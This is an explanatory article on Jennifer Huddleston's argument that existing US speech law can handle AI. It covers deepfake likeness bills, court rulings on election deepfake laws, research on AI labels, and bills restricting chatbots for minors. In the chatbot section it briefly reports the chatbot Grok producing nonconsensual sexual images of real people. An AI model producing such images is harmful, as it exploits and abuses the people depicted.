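# Jennifer Huddleston on AI, the First Amendment and free expression

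## Why Huddleston thinks existing speech law can handle AI

Jennifer Huddleston is an American technology policy analyst and a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Her Cato page, *Jennifer Huddleston*, lists AI, antitrust, online speech and data privacy among her subjects. She previously worked for NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies. Her work there included content moderation and Section 230, according to NetChoice's page *Jennifer Huddleston*. Section 230 is a 1996 US law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post and for moderating it.

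The spread of generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request, has revived old worries about forgery, libel and propaganda, and legislators have responded with bills written specifically for AI. Huddleston thinks most of these bills are a mistake. In her view, the problems are mostly familiar, existing law can deal with them, and special rules for AI are likely to suppress a good deal of lawful speech along with harmful speech.

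### What the law already protects and punishes

The First Amendment bars federal and state government from abridging freedom of speech. It does not bind private companies, so a video site can delete a parody without violating it, though a state that orders the deletion may well be in violation. Courts are especially suspicious of content-based laws, which apply to speech because of its subject or message. Most of these must pass strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. The government has to show a compelling interest and pursue it by the least speech-restrictive means. A rule that applies regardless of what people say, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, faces an easier test. Courts also distrust compelled speech, which the government forces someone to make, such as a mandatory label.

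For ordinary falsehoods, American doctrine prefers counterspeech, which means answering false or harmful speech with more speech instead of legal restriction. Counterspeech can work well, as it did in September 2004 after the CBS program *60 Minutes* aired a report on George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard that relied on memos attributed to his commander. The Politic's *Death by a Thousand Cuts in the AI Revolution* recounts how typography experts soon exposed the memos as forgeries, which required no specific statute.

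Some kinds of speech fall outside this protection. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and a public figure who sues must also prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Fraud is a knowing falsehood used to obtain money or some other benefit. A true threat is a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence. Incitement is speech that is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. There is no general exception for lies, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals.

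A deepfake (realistic synthetic or altered media showing a person saying or doing something they did not) is therefore not unlawful merely because it is fake. If a video shows a dentist confessing to a crime that never happened, the dentist can sue for defamation. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to get money from a grandmother, prosecutors can charge fraud. If a video is an obvious joke about a senator, the First Amendment protects it. The free speech group FIRE takes a similar position to Huddleston's and also lists forgery and "false light" (a privacy claim over misleading portrayals) among the existing legal tools.

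### The law of the horse

Huddleston takes her framework from Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge who spoke at a 1996 conference on the law of cyberspace. Easterbrook observed that courts have decided many cases about horses, including disputes over sales, races, kicks and veterinary care. A law school could teach these cases in a course on the law of the horse, but he thought students would learn more from contracts, torts and property, which supply the rules that decide them. He thought the same of the internet. He also warned that legislators often make mistakes, most of all when a technology is changing fast.

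In *Is AI a Horse or a Zebra*, an article for the *Liberty University Law Review*, Huddleston (2025) starts from Easterbrook's claim that many common law principles, which judges develop case by case, can evolve to meet a general-purpose technology, and she applies it to AI. She grants that a new technology may be a good occasion to ask whether the old principles work as well as they should. But she wants lawmakers to be cautious about stepping in to protect the public from something new that is still changing quickly. She finds that most complaints about AI and free speech rehash the debates of Easterbrook's day, and she concludes that existing frameworks can and should resolve them.

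Huddleston accepts specialized law when AI raises a truly novel question or when existing frameworks prevent people from fully using AI to express themselves. The second exception supports only laws that remove obstacles to AI-assisted speech, so a legislator who wants a new restriction has to show that AI raises a truly novel question. Huddleston's dispute with her critics is largely about how much novelty is enough.

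Huddleston's general outlook has not changed as AI systems have grown stronger. In *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (2026), she argued that there are better ways to balance the technology's risks than shutting down innovation.

Other writers have reached similar conclusions. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends "doing less" because nobody can reliably predict how technology will develop, and because early statutes cause hidden problems such as biased enforcement and industry capture of the regulator. It would leave the issues to judges, case by case. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to give a new medium weaker protection than books or films. *Brown*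 is probably the best authority for this side of the argument because it shows that the First Amendment still binds a state when the medium is new, but it doesn't establish that the categories of punishable speech, which courts developed with human speakers in mind, will cover every harm a new medium makes possible.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein agrees that much of free speech law as applied to AI is a "law of the horse", meaning established principles applied in a new setting. But he also lists questions those principles have not answered, including whether AI as such has constitutional rights.

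### A worked example: the No AI FRAUD Act

Huddleston worries most about the chilling effect, in which people or companies hold back lawful speech because they fear penalties or lawsuits. A law can do this without any conviction or verdict. She illustrates this most fully in a Cato Institute article about the No AI FRAUD Act, a bill that Representatives María Elvira Salazar, a Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, introduced in January 2024. The bill would give every individual a property right in their own likeness and voice, and a right to sue people who used either without permission.

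The bill's first problem is how it defines its terms. Brown (2024), in *AI Fraud Act Could Outlaw Parodies, Political Cartoons, and More*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason* that Huddleston quotes, reports that a "digital depiction" was any replica, imitation or approximation of a person's likeness created or altered, even in part, with digital technology. That covers a cloned pop star, but also a *South Park* episode with a celebrity in it, a reenactment in a true-crime show, and an impression of Joe Biden recorded on a phone. The person depicted could be living or dead, and a label telling viewers that the depiction was unauthorized was no defense. Huddleston adds that the bill would also harm film production, since studios already use such tools to fix a line of dialogue without calling the actor back.

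The bill's sponsors saw the constitutional problem and added a First Amendment defense. As Brown points out, a defense helps only after someone has made a claim. A comedian with a good case still has to hire a lawyer and argue, for instance, that the public interest in the sketch outweighs the celebrity's property interest. Many people cannot afford that, so they take the sketch down or never make it. Huddleston treats the clause as a sign of how much protected speech the bill would have affected.

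Platforms had even less reason to risk a lawsuit. The bill made liable anyone who published or distributed an unauthorized depiction, and anyone who knowingly helped, which could include a video site or the maker of an image generator. A site earns almost nothing from any one parody and could lose a lawsuit over it, so it costs less to remove whatever looks risky. Huddleston expected the lost speech to include parody videos on TikTok, AI-generated political cartoons, and even translations of a song or message that kept the original voice.

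Her account of incentives is convincing, but she overstates one legal point. She writes that courts have protected parody and sampling as "fair use", the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, so a ban on them would likely violate the First Amendment. Parody has strong support in the case law, but courts have split on sampling. In 2005 a federal appeals court told musicians to get a license or not sample at all, and another appeals court later disagreed.

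### What the copyright comparison supports

The bill never took effect, so nobody can measure how much speech it would have chilled. For evidence, Huddleston compares it with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law under which a platform keeps its protection from copyright suits if it promptly removes material after a complaint. She notes that DMCA claims took down a law school's panel on music copyright and drew a *Star Wars* parody into a dispute. She also writes that about 40 percent of takedown notices in 2016 "were found to be invalid, false, or misleading."

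That figure looks too high, or at least too certain. In the best-known study, published in 2016, Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield took a random sample from more than 108 million takedown requests made in 2013, nearly all of them about Google's search results. About 4 percent targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work. Roughly another 28 percent raised clear questions about their validity, for example because the notice left out required information or the material might have been fair use. The researchers judged the requests from the documents and linked pages, without court rulings, and a questionable notice may still concern a real infringement.

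Even the smaller number supports Huddleston's argument. One request in twenty-five comes to more than four million demands to remove the wrong thing in six months. The study does not show how much parody disappeared or how a likeness law would compare. Copyright complaints come mostly from companies that send them in bulk by machine, whereas likeness complaints would come from everyone from record labels to angry politicians, and it is hard to say which group would make more bad claims.

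### What became of the bill

The No AI FRAUD Act expired with the 118th Congress in January 2025 without a floor vote. Its main idea survived in the NO FAKES Act, and Salazar and Dean now lead the House version (Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act by voice vote on June 18, 2026. The bill would create a federal intellectual property right over digital replicas of a person's voice or visual likeness, and would make both producers and distributors of unauthorized replicas liable, according to lawyer Kirsten Donaldson's summary for the firm Holland & Knight (2026). Platforms would have to take down unlicensed deepfakes (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026), so Huddleston's DMCA comparison fits this bill better than it fits the No AI FRAUD Act, which she was writing about.

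The drafters seem to have accepted some of the criticism of the definitions, though. The version of the NO FAKES Act introduced in 2025 covered only "highly realistic" computer-generated replicas and listed exclusions for news, commentary, satire and parody. A cartoon on *South Park* would be safe under that text. A realistic satirical video would be protected only if someone decided that it counted as satire, and the platform would have to make that decision first.

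Senator Ted Cruz raised this sort of worry on September 30, 2026, when Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz objected on free speech grounds, asking whether the bill might apply to satire from *The Onion* or the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares. Blackburn answered that it posed no threat to free speech and was aimed at scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Her Democratic co-sponsor, Chris Coons, called it the most "ready-to-go" AI bill there was. A single objection blocks a unanimous consent request. The Senate can still hold an ordinary vote, but the bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

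Cruz pointed instead to his own TAKE IT DOWN Act, which he described as the only major AI-related bill to become law in this Congress. The act makes it a crime to publish sexually explicit images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Congress defined the offense by the harm, so the act is not much like a law of the horse, but Congress did write AI into the offense and had to pass a new statute to do so.

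Huddleston uses Easterbrook's 1996 lecture against likeness bills, but in that lecture the judge also recommended creating property rights where none existed, so that people online could bargain with one another. A right to license one's own voice is arguably such a property right. State law already offers a patchy version of it. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over a commercial that used a sound-alike. Supporters of a federal right can say they are extending an old principle. Huddleston's better argument against the bills is about breadth and liability, and it does not depend on Easterbrook.

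### Lessig's reply, and hers

Lawrence Lessig, then a professor at Harvard Law School, answered Easterbrook in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1999. He argued that general rules depend on unstated facts about the physical world, and that a new technology can make those facts no longer true while the wording of the rule stays the same. A ban on selling pornography to children needs little enforcement in a shop, because the clerk can see that a customer is twelve. Website operators in 1999 could not see their customers, so the ban largely stopped working and lawmakers faced a new choice.

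For AI, the missing facts would be that convincing forgeries are expensive and that experts can usually spot them. Experts caught the forged Bush memos in 2004 because the forger had been careless about typography. Defamation law likewise depends on there being a manageable number of lies, each with an author who can be found. Meetali Jain, who directs the Tech Justice Law Project and sues AI companies, told The Politic that the difference is "about scale" and that it calls for new legislation. *Digital Doppelgängers*, a student essay, goes further and argues that every exception to free speech assumes a human actor whose state of mind a court can examine, and that deepfakes spread falsehood without one.

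That last claim is too strong. Somebody normally asks for the deepfake and somebody posts it, and a court can examine what they knew. The claim holds up better when a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, since no human intended the statement. In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves would adapt defamation law to such cases. They would give AI companies some leeway for unavoidable mistakes, but require them to warn users about false output and keep search records for a limited time so that plaintiffs can prove harm. Easterbrook might have seen this as a normal use of common law, though the duties would be new.

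The hardest example for Huddleston's side comes from a writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography, partly because making such images involved no real child. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the justices could not have imagined AI producing this material at scale, and that the reasoning of *Ashcroft* at least deserves reconsideration. This example clearly supports Lessig, because a general rule already exists, but AI has changed the facts it relied on and the settled answer may be wrong.

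Huddleston argues in an article for the Cato Institute that the concerns AI raises are about "bad actors' use of a technology, and not the technology itself." Photoshop, voice recording and film effects all raised fears of false endorsements and stolen likenesses. Laws against fraudulent misrepresentation still apply, and she expects social norms to adjust as they did to the camera, with people learning what they can trust. More recently, she told The Politic that it is better to look at existing laws than to rush to pass new ones, and suggested that companies could set standards as issues arise.

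Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University who leads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, disputes both halves of this in the same article. She says that "existing abstract theories" are plainly not deterring bad actors, and that tech companies are not regulating themselves properly. Her most telling point, about norms, is that teaching the public to recognize fakes may help when the harm is deception but does little about exploitation or abuse, where the harm doesn't depend on anyone believing the image. Students who know that a nude picture of a classmate is fake can still pass it around the school.

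## Election deepfake laws and AI labels

A fake video of a candidate does most of its harm when voters believe it, so Huddleston's reliance on public skepticism should work best in elections. She made her case to the Senate twice in the fall of 2023. States still passed laws against election deepfakes, and federal judges have since ruled against laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, partly for reasons similar to hers.

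### What she told the Senate

In a September 2023 statement, Huddleston pointed out that "truth in advertising" laws do not apply to political ads. Regulators can punish a company for lying about its product, but they generally do not punish a candidate for lying about an opponent. The First Amendment protects political speech, including ads, so the government can intervene only narrowly and for a compelling reason. In her view, candidates can still sue for defamation, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) can apply its existing rules to anyone who breaks them with AI.

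The FEC later took much the same view. In September 2024 it declined to write new rules for AI and said that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology someone uses. Huddleston is right that existing law still applies, but it covers less than her statement suggests. The ban mainly applies to candidates and their agents who pretend to act for an opponent, and to people who impersonate a campaign to raise money. It probably doesn't apply to a private citizen who clones a senator's voice to fake a confession of bribery.

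Huddleston expected platforms and voters to deal with much of the remaining problem of election deepfakes. Google had just announced that political advertisers would have to disclose their use of AI. She thought other platforms would try different rules, and that this would produce good practices faster than legislation would. She also thought voters would become warier and might come to see deepfakes as an annoyance like spam email. In November, Huddleston (2023) told the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings on AI policy, that lawmakers should consider educating the public as well as regulating.

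### Two objections to labels

Both statements criticize disclosure mandates, which are legal requirements to state that AI made or altered content. A campaign might use AI to translate an ad, add subtitles, remove a disruption from a shot or spell-check the script, and none of this deceives anyone. Huddleston argued that under many definitions, some or all of these ads would need the same label as a deceptive one, so voters would learn very little from the label. In November she added image filters and GIFs to the list and predicted that people would tire of the warnings.

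This is a good argument against a badly drafted label, but better drafting can fix most of the problems it raises. Google's policy exempted edits that don't affect an ad's claims, such as cropping and color correction, and a legislature can do the same. California's AB 2355, a 2024 law on ads by political committees, is aimed at AI content that would look authentic or substantially change a reasonable person's understanding. A spell-checked script would not need a label under a rule like that.

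Translation is a harder case. If an ad uses software to clone a candidate's voice and make her speak fluent Vietnamese, it shows her saying words she never said, and most viewers will think she said them. Hawaii's 2024 deepfake law would probably have covered that ad even though its message was honest, so Huddleston's example still works there.

Her other objection is legal, and better drafting does not resolve it. A mandatory label is compelled speech, and a speaker can object to it even if it is accurate and useful. Huddleston only touched on this in 2023, when she asked senators to consider whether a rule would intervene in speech by "silencing or requiring" it. Judges have since developed the point much further. The objection does not apply to Google's rules for advertisers, since Google is a private company.

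### The case for a law

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. Reporters quickly exposed the hoax, but a voter who heard the call and missed the news could have stayed home, and could not have voted after the primary was over. The counterspeech doctrine has always had this limit. Justice Louis Brandeis, who gave the doctrine its classic form in 1927, recommended more speech "if there be time" to expose the falsehood.

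A defamation suit is even slower. Dominion Voting Systems sued Fox News in March 2021 over false claims about the 2020 election, and Fox didn't settle until April 2023. A candidate with an equally strong case would win long after the election.

Regulators and prosecutors used existing law against Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, with mixed results. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for the calls' misleading caller ID. A state jury acquitted him in June 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Huddleston's side can cite the fine as evidence that existing law works, though her opponents can cite the acquittal.

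The main legal obstacle to a new law is *United States v. Alvarez*, the 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Xavier Alvarez, a board member of a California water district, had lied at a public meeting about having received the Congressional Medal of Honor. Four justices concluded that the government cannot punish a statement merely because it is false, and that it generally needs to show some further harm, such as fraud or defamation. They also thought counterspeech would work, since the government could publish a database of medal winners and the public had already ridiculed Alvarez. Two more justices agreed that the law was invalid, but on narrower grounds.

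*Destined to Deceive*, a student note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that deepfakes differ from the lie in *Alvarez*, a man's false boast at a meeting. No database can list everything a candidate never did. Deepfake makers are often anonymous, so they escape ridicule, and people trust video more than a boast. Deepfakes also have a victim, either the candidate or the voters. The note relies on Justice Stephen Breyer's separate opinion in *Alvarez*, where he wrote that political lies are especially likely to change what people do. In the same passage, however, he warned that prosecuting them is especially dangerous because a prosecution can itself change the result of an election.

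The most obvious narrow law would punish people who knowingly use a realistic fake to deceive voters shortly before an election. The student note prefers a "foreseeable harm" standard. Many deepfake laws ask whether a reasonable viewer would believe the fake. The note would ask whether a reasonable person in the poster's position would have foreseen the harm, and would let a court weigh all the circumstances:

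- how realistic the fake is
- who posted it, where and when
- who was likely to see it
- whether it had a label, and how easily someone could remove the label
- whom it depicts, and doing what

In 2019, researchers at MIT made a deepfake video of Richard Nixon announcing that the Apollo 11 astronauts were stranded on the moon. It could fool a reasonable viewer, but they made it to teach people about deepfakes, so they would probably not be liable. Someone might be liable, however, for sharing a crude fake with a group of partisans eager to believe it. The note's reason is that a gullible person's vote counts the same as anyone else's.

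The weakness is that a speaker cannot easily tell in advance what is legal. The note's answer is that someone who carelessly shares a clip without realizing it is fake could not foresee the harm and would not be liable. That protects people who are fooled, but it protects a comedian less, because the comedian knows the clip is fake and can nearly always foresee that somebody will believe it.

### California's two laws

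In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan," posted a mock campaign ad in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." Elon Musk reposted it, and Governor Gavin Newsom said ads like it should be illegal. Newsom signed two bills on September 17. A Federalist Society commentary sympathetic to Kohls describes them in detail.

AB 2839 banned people from distributing realistic fake media that showed a candidate saying or doing something that never happened, if it was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered some fakes about election officials and voting equipment. The ban began 120 days before an election, according to The Washington Times (2025), and continued afterwards for some content. Anyone who received the material could sue. Satire was exempt only if it was labeled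 as manipulated "for purposes of satire or parody." On a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text.

Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled against the whole law in *Kohls v. Bonta* in August 2025. He found that it discriminated by content and speaker, and also by viewpoint, since a deepfake that flattered a candidate was legal. He therefore applied strict scrutiny, agreeing that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections but holding that it had not chosen the least restrictive means. Defamation, privacy and copyright law already gave people some recourse, and the state could have tried fact-checking or public education first. He also found the law too vague, because a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might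 please her base and repel everyone else. California's lawyer would not say whether the Harris video broke the law.

The labeling requirement also failed. The label would have filled the screen on many videos, and Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer for satire "would kill the joke." He added that an unduly burdensome label is unconstitutional even when it is accurate.

Most of this is close to what Huddleston told the Senate. The ruling gave less support to her claim that existing law can handle the problem, because Mendez accepted evidence that deepfakes can change how people vote or keep them from voting. The two sides' experts also disagreed about counterspeech. California's expert said deepfakes spread too fast for a government to counteract, while the challengers' expert pointed to Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on X, and to Musk's chatbot Grok. Mendez sided with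 the challengers because strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state. He did not find that a Community Note would reach voters in time, and a note would not have reached people who got a phone call.

AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes and let users report them. In his *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), Mendez held that Section 230, the platform liability law, overrode AB 2655. He did not rule on the First Amendment claims, so the order neither supports nor undermines Huddleston's speech argument.

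The first injunction protects only Kohls and the two other plaintiffs, and the second protects only X and the video site Rumble. California appealed in September 2025. *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, describes appeal briefs about AB 2655 but lists no decision from the Ninth Circuit.

### Hawaii's Act 191

Hawaii's Act 191 carried criminal and civil penalties. From February of each election year until the general election, it banned people from recklessly distributing realistic fake "advertisements" that risked harming a candidate or changing votes. An advertisement was almost any communication that supported or opposed a candidate, apart from items such as bumper stickers. A first offense could bring 30 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, according to The Federalist's *In a Big Win for Free Speech, Judge Blocks Hawaii Law* (2026). A disclaimer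 made the media legal, but anyone who edited an existing image also had to cite the original.

The satire site The Babylon Bee and a Honolulu resident, Dawn O'Brien, sued before anyone had enforced the law against them. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs, one of which read "Satire and parody require labels." She decided to post nothing rather than risk prosecution. In *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park counted that self-censorship as an injury. It is a clear example of a chilling effect, though O'Brien was also preparing a lawsuit.

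Hawaii argued that satire was safe because no reasonable person would believe it. Park rejected this, partly because readers had mistaken the Bee's headlines for real news. Her point helped the Bee in court, but it also suggests that some voters fall for satire.

Park struck the law down on January 30, 2026. Like Mendez, she accepted that the state had a compelling interest but found that less restrictive alternatives existed. Calvert (2026) lists them in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*: crowd-sourced fact-checking, factual statements by the state, voter education and a database of known deceptive content. Such a database is feasible, but it helps only after someone has spotted the fake. Hawaii settled in May and paid more than $118,000 in attorneys' fees, according to *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at ADF.

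### Whether a narrower law can survive

Mendez suggested that California could narrow its law to cover only falsehoods that actually interfere with voting or intimidate voters, or only checkable claims about when, where and how to vote. He also suggested that the state could let only candidates who had suffered harm sue. The Supreme Court had also said in a 2018 footnote that it did not doubt a state may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Such a ban would have covered the fake Biden call if the call misled voters about the effect of voting in the primary. It would not cover a fake bribery confession the night before an election, which is what many candidates fear most.

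A ban on knowing deception is in more doubt. AB 2839 already required the distributor to know the content was false or to recklessly disregard the truth, and it was still struck down. In his 2024 order, Mendez wrote that the First Amendment would protect even "knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm," according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Judge blocks Newsom's new 'anti-parody' law*. That is hard to reconcile with his later list and with defamation law, which punishes such falsehoods. The student note's standard looks even weaker, since a judge who found "reasonably likely to harm" too vague would probably find foreseeable harm too vague as well.

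Montana's 2025 law covered a shorter period, the last 60 days before an election, and applied to AI content meant to deceive voters, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). Dan Bartel, a former state senator, had sent mailers with AI images of three candidates holding pride flags. In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters held that the law violated the First Amendment and ruled for the political committee that had challenged it, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

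In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block Minnesota's 2023 ban on political deepfakes during a lawsuit because the challenger, a state legislator, had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The ban remains in force for that procedural reason, and the court did not rule that it is constitutional.

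Mendez objected partly because AB 2839's label requirement singled out satire and candidates' own content, when the state could have required labels on deceptive content generally. A general rule would avoid that problem, but it would still compel political speech and so face strict scrutiny in his court. The California lawsuits did not challenge AB 2355, the committee-ad law, so they did not test its label requirement. A judge declined to block a different California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data, and xAI has appealed (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*), but that disclosure is very different from a warning label on satire.

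Campaigns therefore went into the 2026 midterms with no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states, according to the lawyer Shapanka in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*.

### What studies have found

The best evidence for Huddleston's relaxed view comes from the 2024 elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI that *Wired* had collected from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of these. For the rest, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, such as by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. This fits her claims that much campaign AI is harmless and that the deceptive uses are an old problem. But journalists can collect only the fakes they find, and the study did not measure whether any of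 the fakes changed a vote. Tools for making realistic video have also improved a great deal since 2024.

Experiments on labels give less support to both sides. In a 2025 study, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds. The messages were written arguments, which can be sound whoever writes them, so the result may not apply to fake videos.

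Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested warnings on video in three experiments with fewer than 300 participants each. They showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and warned some of them beforehand that it was fake. Many of those warned still relied on the confession when they judged the person, including some who believed the warning. This supports Huddleston's doubts about labels, but it also weakens the case for her alternative. If a warning about a specific video does not fully work, a general habit of skepticism probably won't either, and a fact-check that arrives the next day is even less likely to.

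Skepticism also has a downside that Huddleston says little about. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024, in experiments with nearly 5,000 American and British participants, that an "AI-generated" label made people doubt both true and false headlines. Politicians can exploit the same doubt without any label. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally in Michigan was an AI fake.

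## Chatbot restrictions and whether AI output is speech

Nobody doubted that the election deepfakes were speech, because people chose to publish them. A chatbot's reply is harder to classify because usually no person has read it before the user does. Huddleston and Christopher Gardner wrote about chatbots in a Cato blog post in February 2026, after she joined a lighthearted conference debate on whether to ban them. They argue that a ban would remove a lot of useful and lawful speech, and that milder measures could address the harm.

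### What a ban would catch

A law banning chatbots has to define them, and Huddleston and Gardner doubt that anyone can do this well. Legislators can easily forget customer service bots and specialist professional tools. An exception for education might protect Khan Academy's tutoring software, but it would probably not cover general-purpose chatbots, which can give students similar help. If the law lists approved uses, officials end up deciding which conversations are worth having. Huddleston and Gardner point out that regulators don't have to judge expression when they approve a car.

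The post also describes what users would lose. Some people with autism use ChatGPT to work out how to handle an argument with a roommate, and it can describe a blind user's surroundings. The post also cites 30 users of Replika, a companion app, who credited it with stopping them from attempting suicide. Huddleston and Gardner admit that these are anecdotes. The 30 come from a survey of 1,006 students that Bethanie Maples and colleagues published in 2024. All the students had used Replika for more than a month, so the survey left out anyone who had a bad experience and quit earlier. They were also all adults, so the survey is weak evidence about children, the subject of most of the current bills.

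The post relies on companies and parents to protect minors. Meta and OpenAI have announced parental controls, developers test their models for harmful replies, and groups such as Common Sense Media publish guidance for families. Common Sense Media is an awkward example for Huddleston because it concluded in 2025 that nobody under 18 should use AI companions, and it backed a California bill to keep children away from many of them. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it might amount to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots, which is close to Huddleston's worry.

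The post also mentions the sexual images that the chatbot Grok made of people without their consent. Huddleston and Gardner respond that existing law probably covers such images, and that legislators could update it if it doesn't. Huddleston has criticized disclosure mandates, but she and Gardner write that a ban would restrict more than a requirement that companies tell users they are talking to software. They don't endorse such a requirement.

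### What the GUARD Act would prohibit

Senator Josh Hawley's *GUARD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would bar people under 18 from "AI companions," but adults could still use companions and every other chatbot after passing any required age check. Huddleston and Gardner therefore describe the text inaccurately when they call it a "bill to ban AI chatbots."

They were writing about the October 2025 version, though, and it gave them some reason to worry. It defined a companion as a chatbot that gives human-like responses and is designed to "encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. A cautious lawyer could easily decide that this included ChatGPT. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, similarly warned in *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) that such laws often end up regulating general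 chatbots as well.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The text the committee sent to the full Senate in May is narrower in most respects, but its fines are higher.

| | October 2025 text | May 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Every user of a general chatbot | Users of AI companions |
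| Offense concerning suicide | Offering a chatbot that encourages or promotes suicide, whatever the user's age | Offering a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Maximum fine per offense | $100,000 | $250,000 |

In both versions, the company commits the offense only if it knows of the danger or recklessly disregards it. Both also exempt chatbots that can serve only a narrow purpose, which covers the customer service bots in Huddleston's post.

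Under the May text, a companion must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user. It must also show lasting affection, take part in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user," or keep up a persona while presenting itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. The phrase about emotional disclosures is the loosest part. If a sixteen-year-old told a homework chatbot that his parents were divorcing, and it replied warmly and asked how he was sleeping, the company would have to guess whether its product had become a companion. Checking everyone's age or shutting teenagers out would be safer than guessing wrong, and either would be a chilling effect of the kind Huddleston describes. Civil liberties and privacy groups also called the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would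 bar minors from interacting with AI*.

The sexual content provisions have the best chance in court. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages, and it applied a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. The rest of the bill covers mostly nonsexual conversations, and *Brown*, the video game case, protects minors' access to most nonsexual speech. To defend those provisions, the government would have to explain why talking with a fictional character is so different from playing one in a video game.

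The GUARD Act went onto the Senate's calendar in May and has not become law. K-12 Dive reports that the House has a bipartisan companion bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that senators hoped in November to pass online safety measures as part of the annual defense bill, but the Hawley measure in the Senate's package was a different bill, about lawsuits by victims of child sexual exploitation. There are also rival proposals. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee has advanced four child-safety measures, on chatbots and addictive design, that conflict with a package the House has already passed. The GUARD Act lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

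### New York and professional advice

New York legislators have proposed restricting what chatbots tell adults as well. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez's bill, S7263, would make companies liable when a chatbot acts as a licensed professional. Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, points out that a person who gives medical advice while pretending to be a doctor already faces criminal liability if the advice makes someone sick. She wants the same standard for chatbots. Her argument from existing law is quite close in form to Huddleston's.

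The bill's critics say it covers much more than impersonation. StateScoop's *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots from giving legal, medical* reports that it would prohibit chatbots from giving legal or medical advice and let users sue. Reason (2026) adds that the original version also covered engineering, architecture, social work and veterinary medicine, among other fields. Bloomberg Government's commentary *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that courts would have to guess at the line between lawful information and unauthorized practice. A tenant can learn from a neighbor or a library book how much notice a landlord must give, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's owner risked a lawsuit for providing the same answer.

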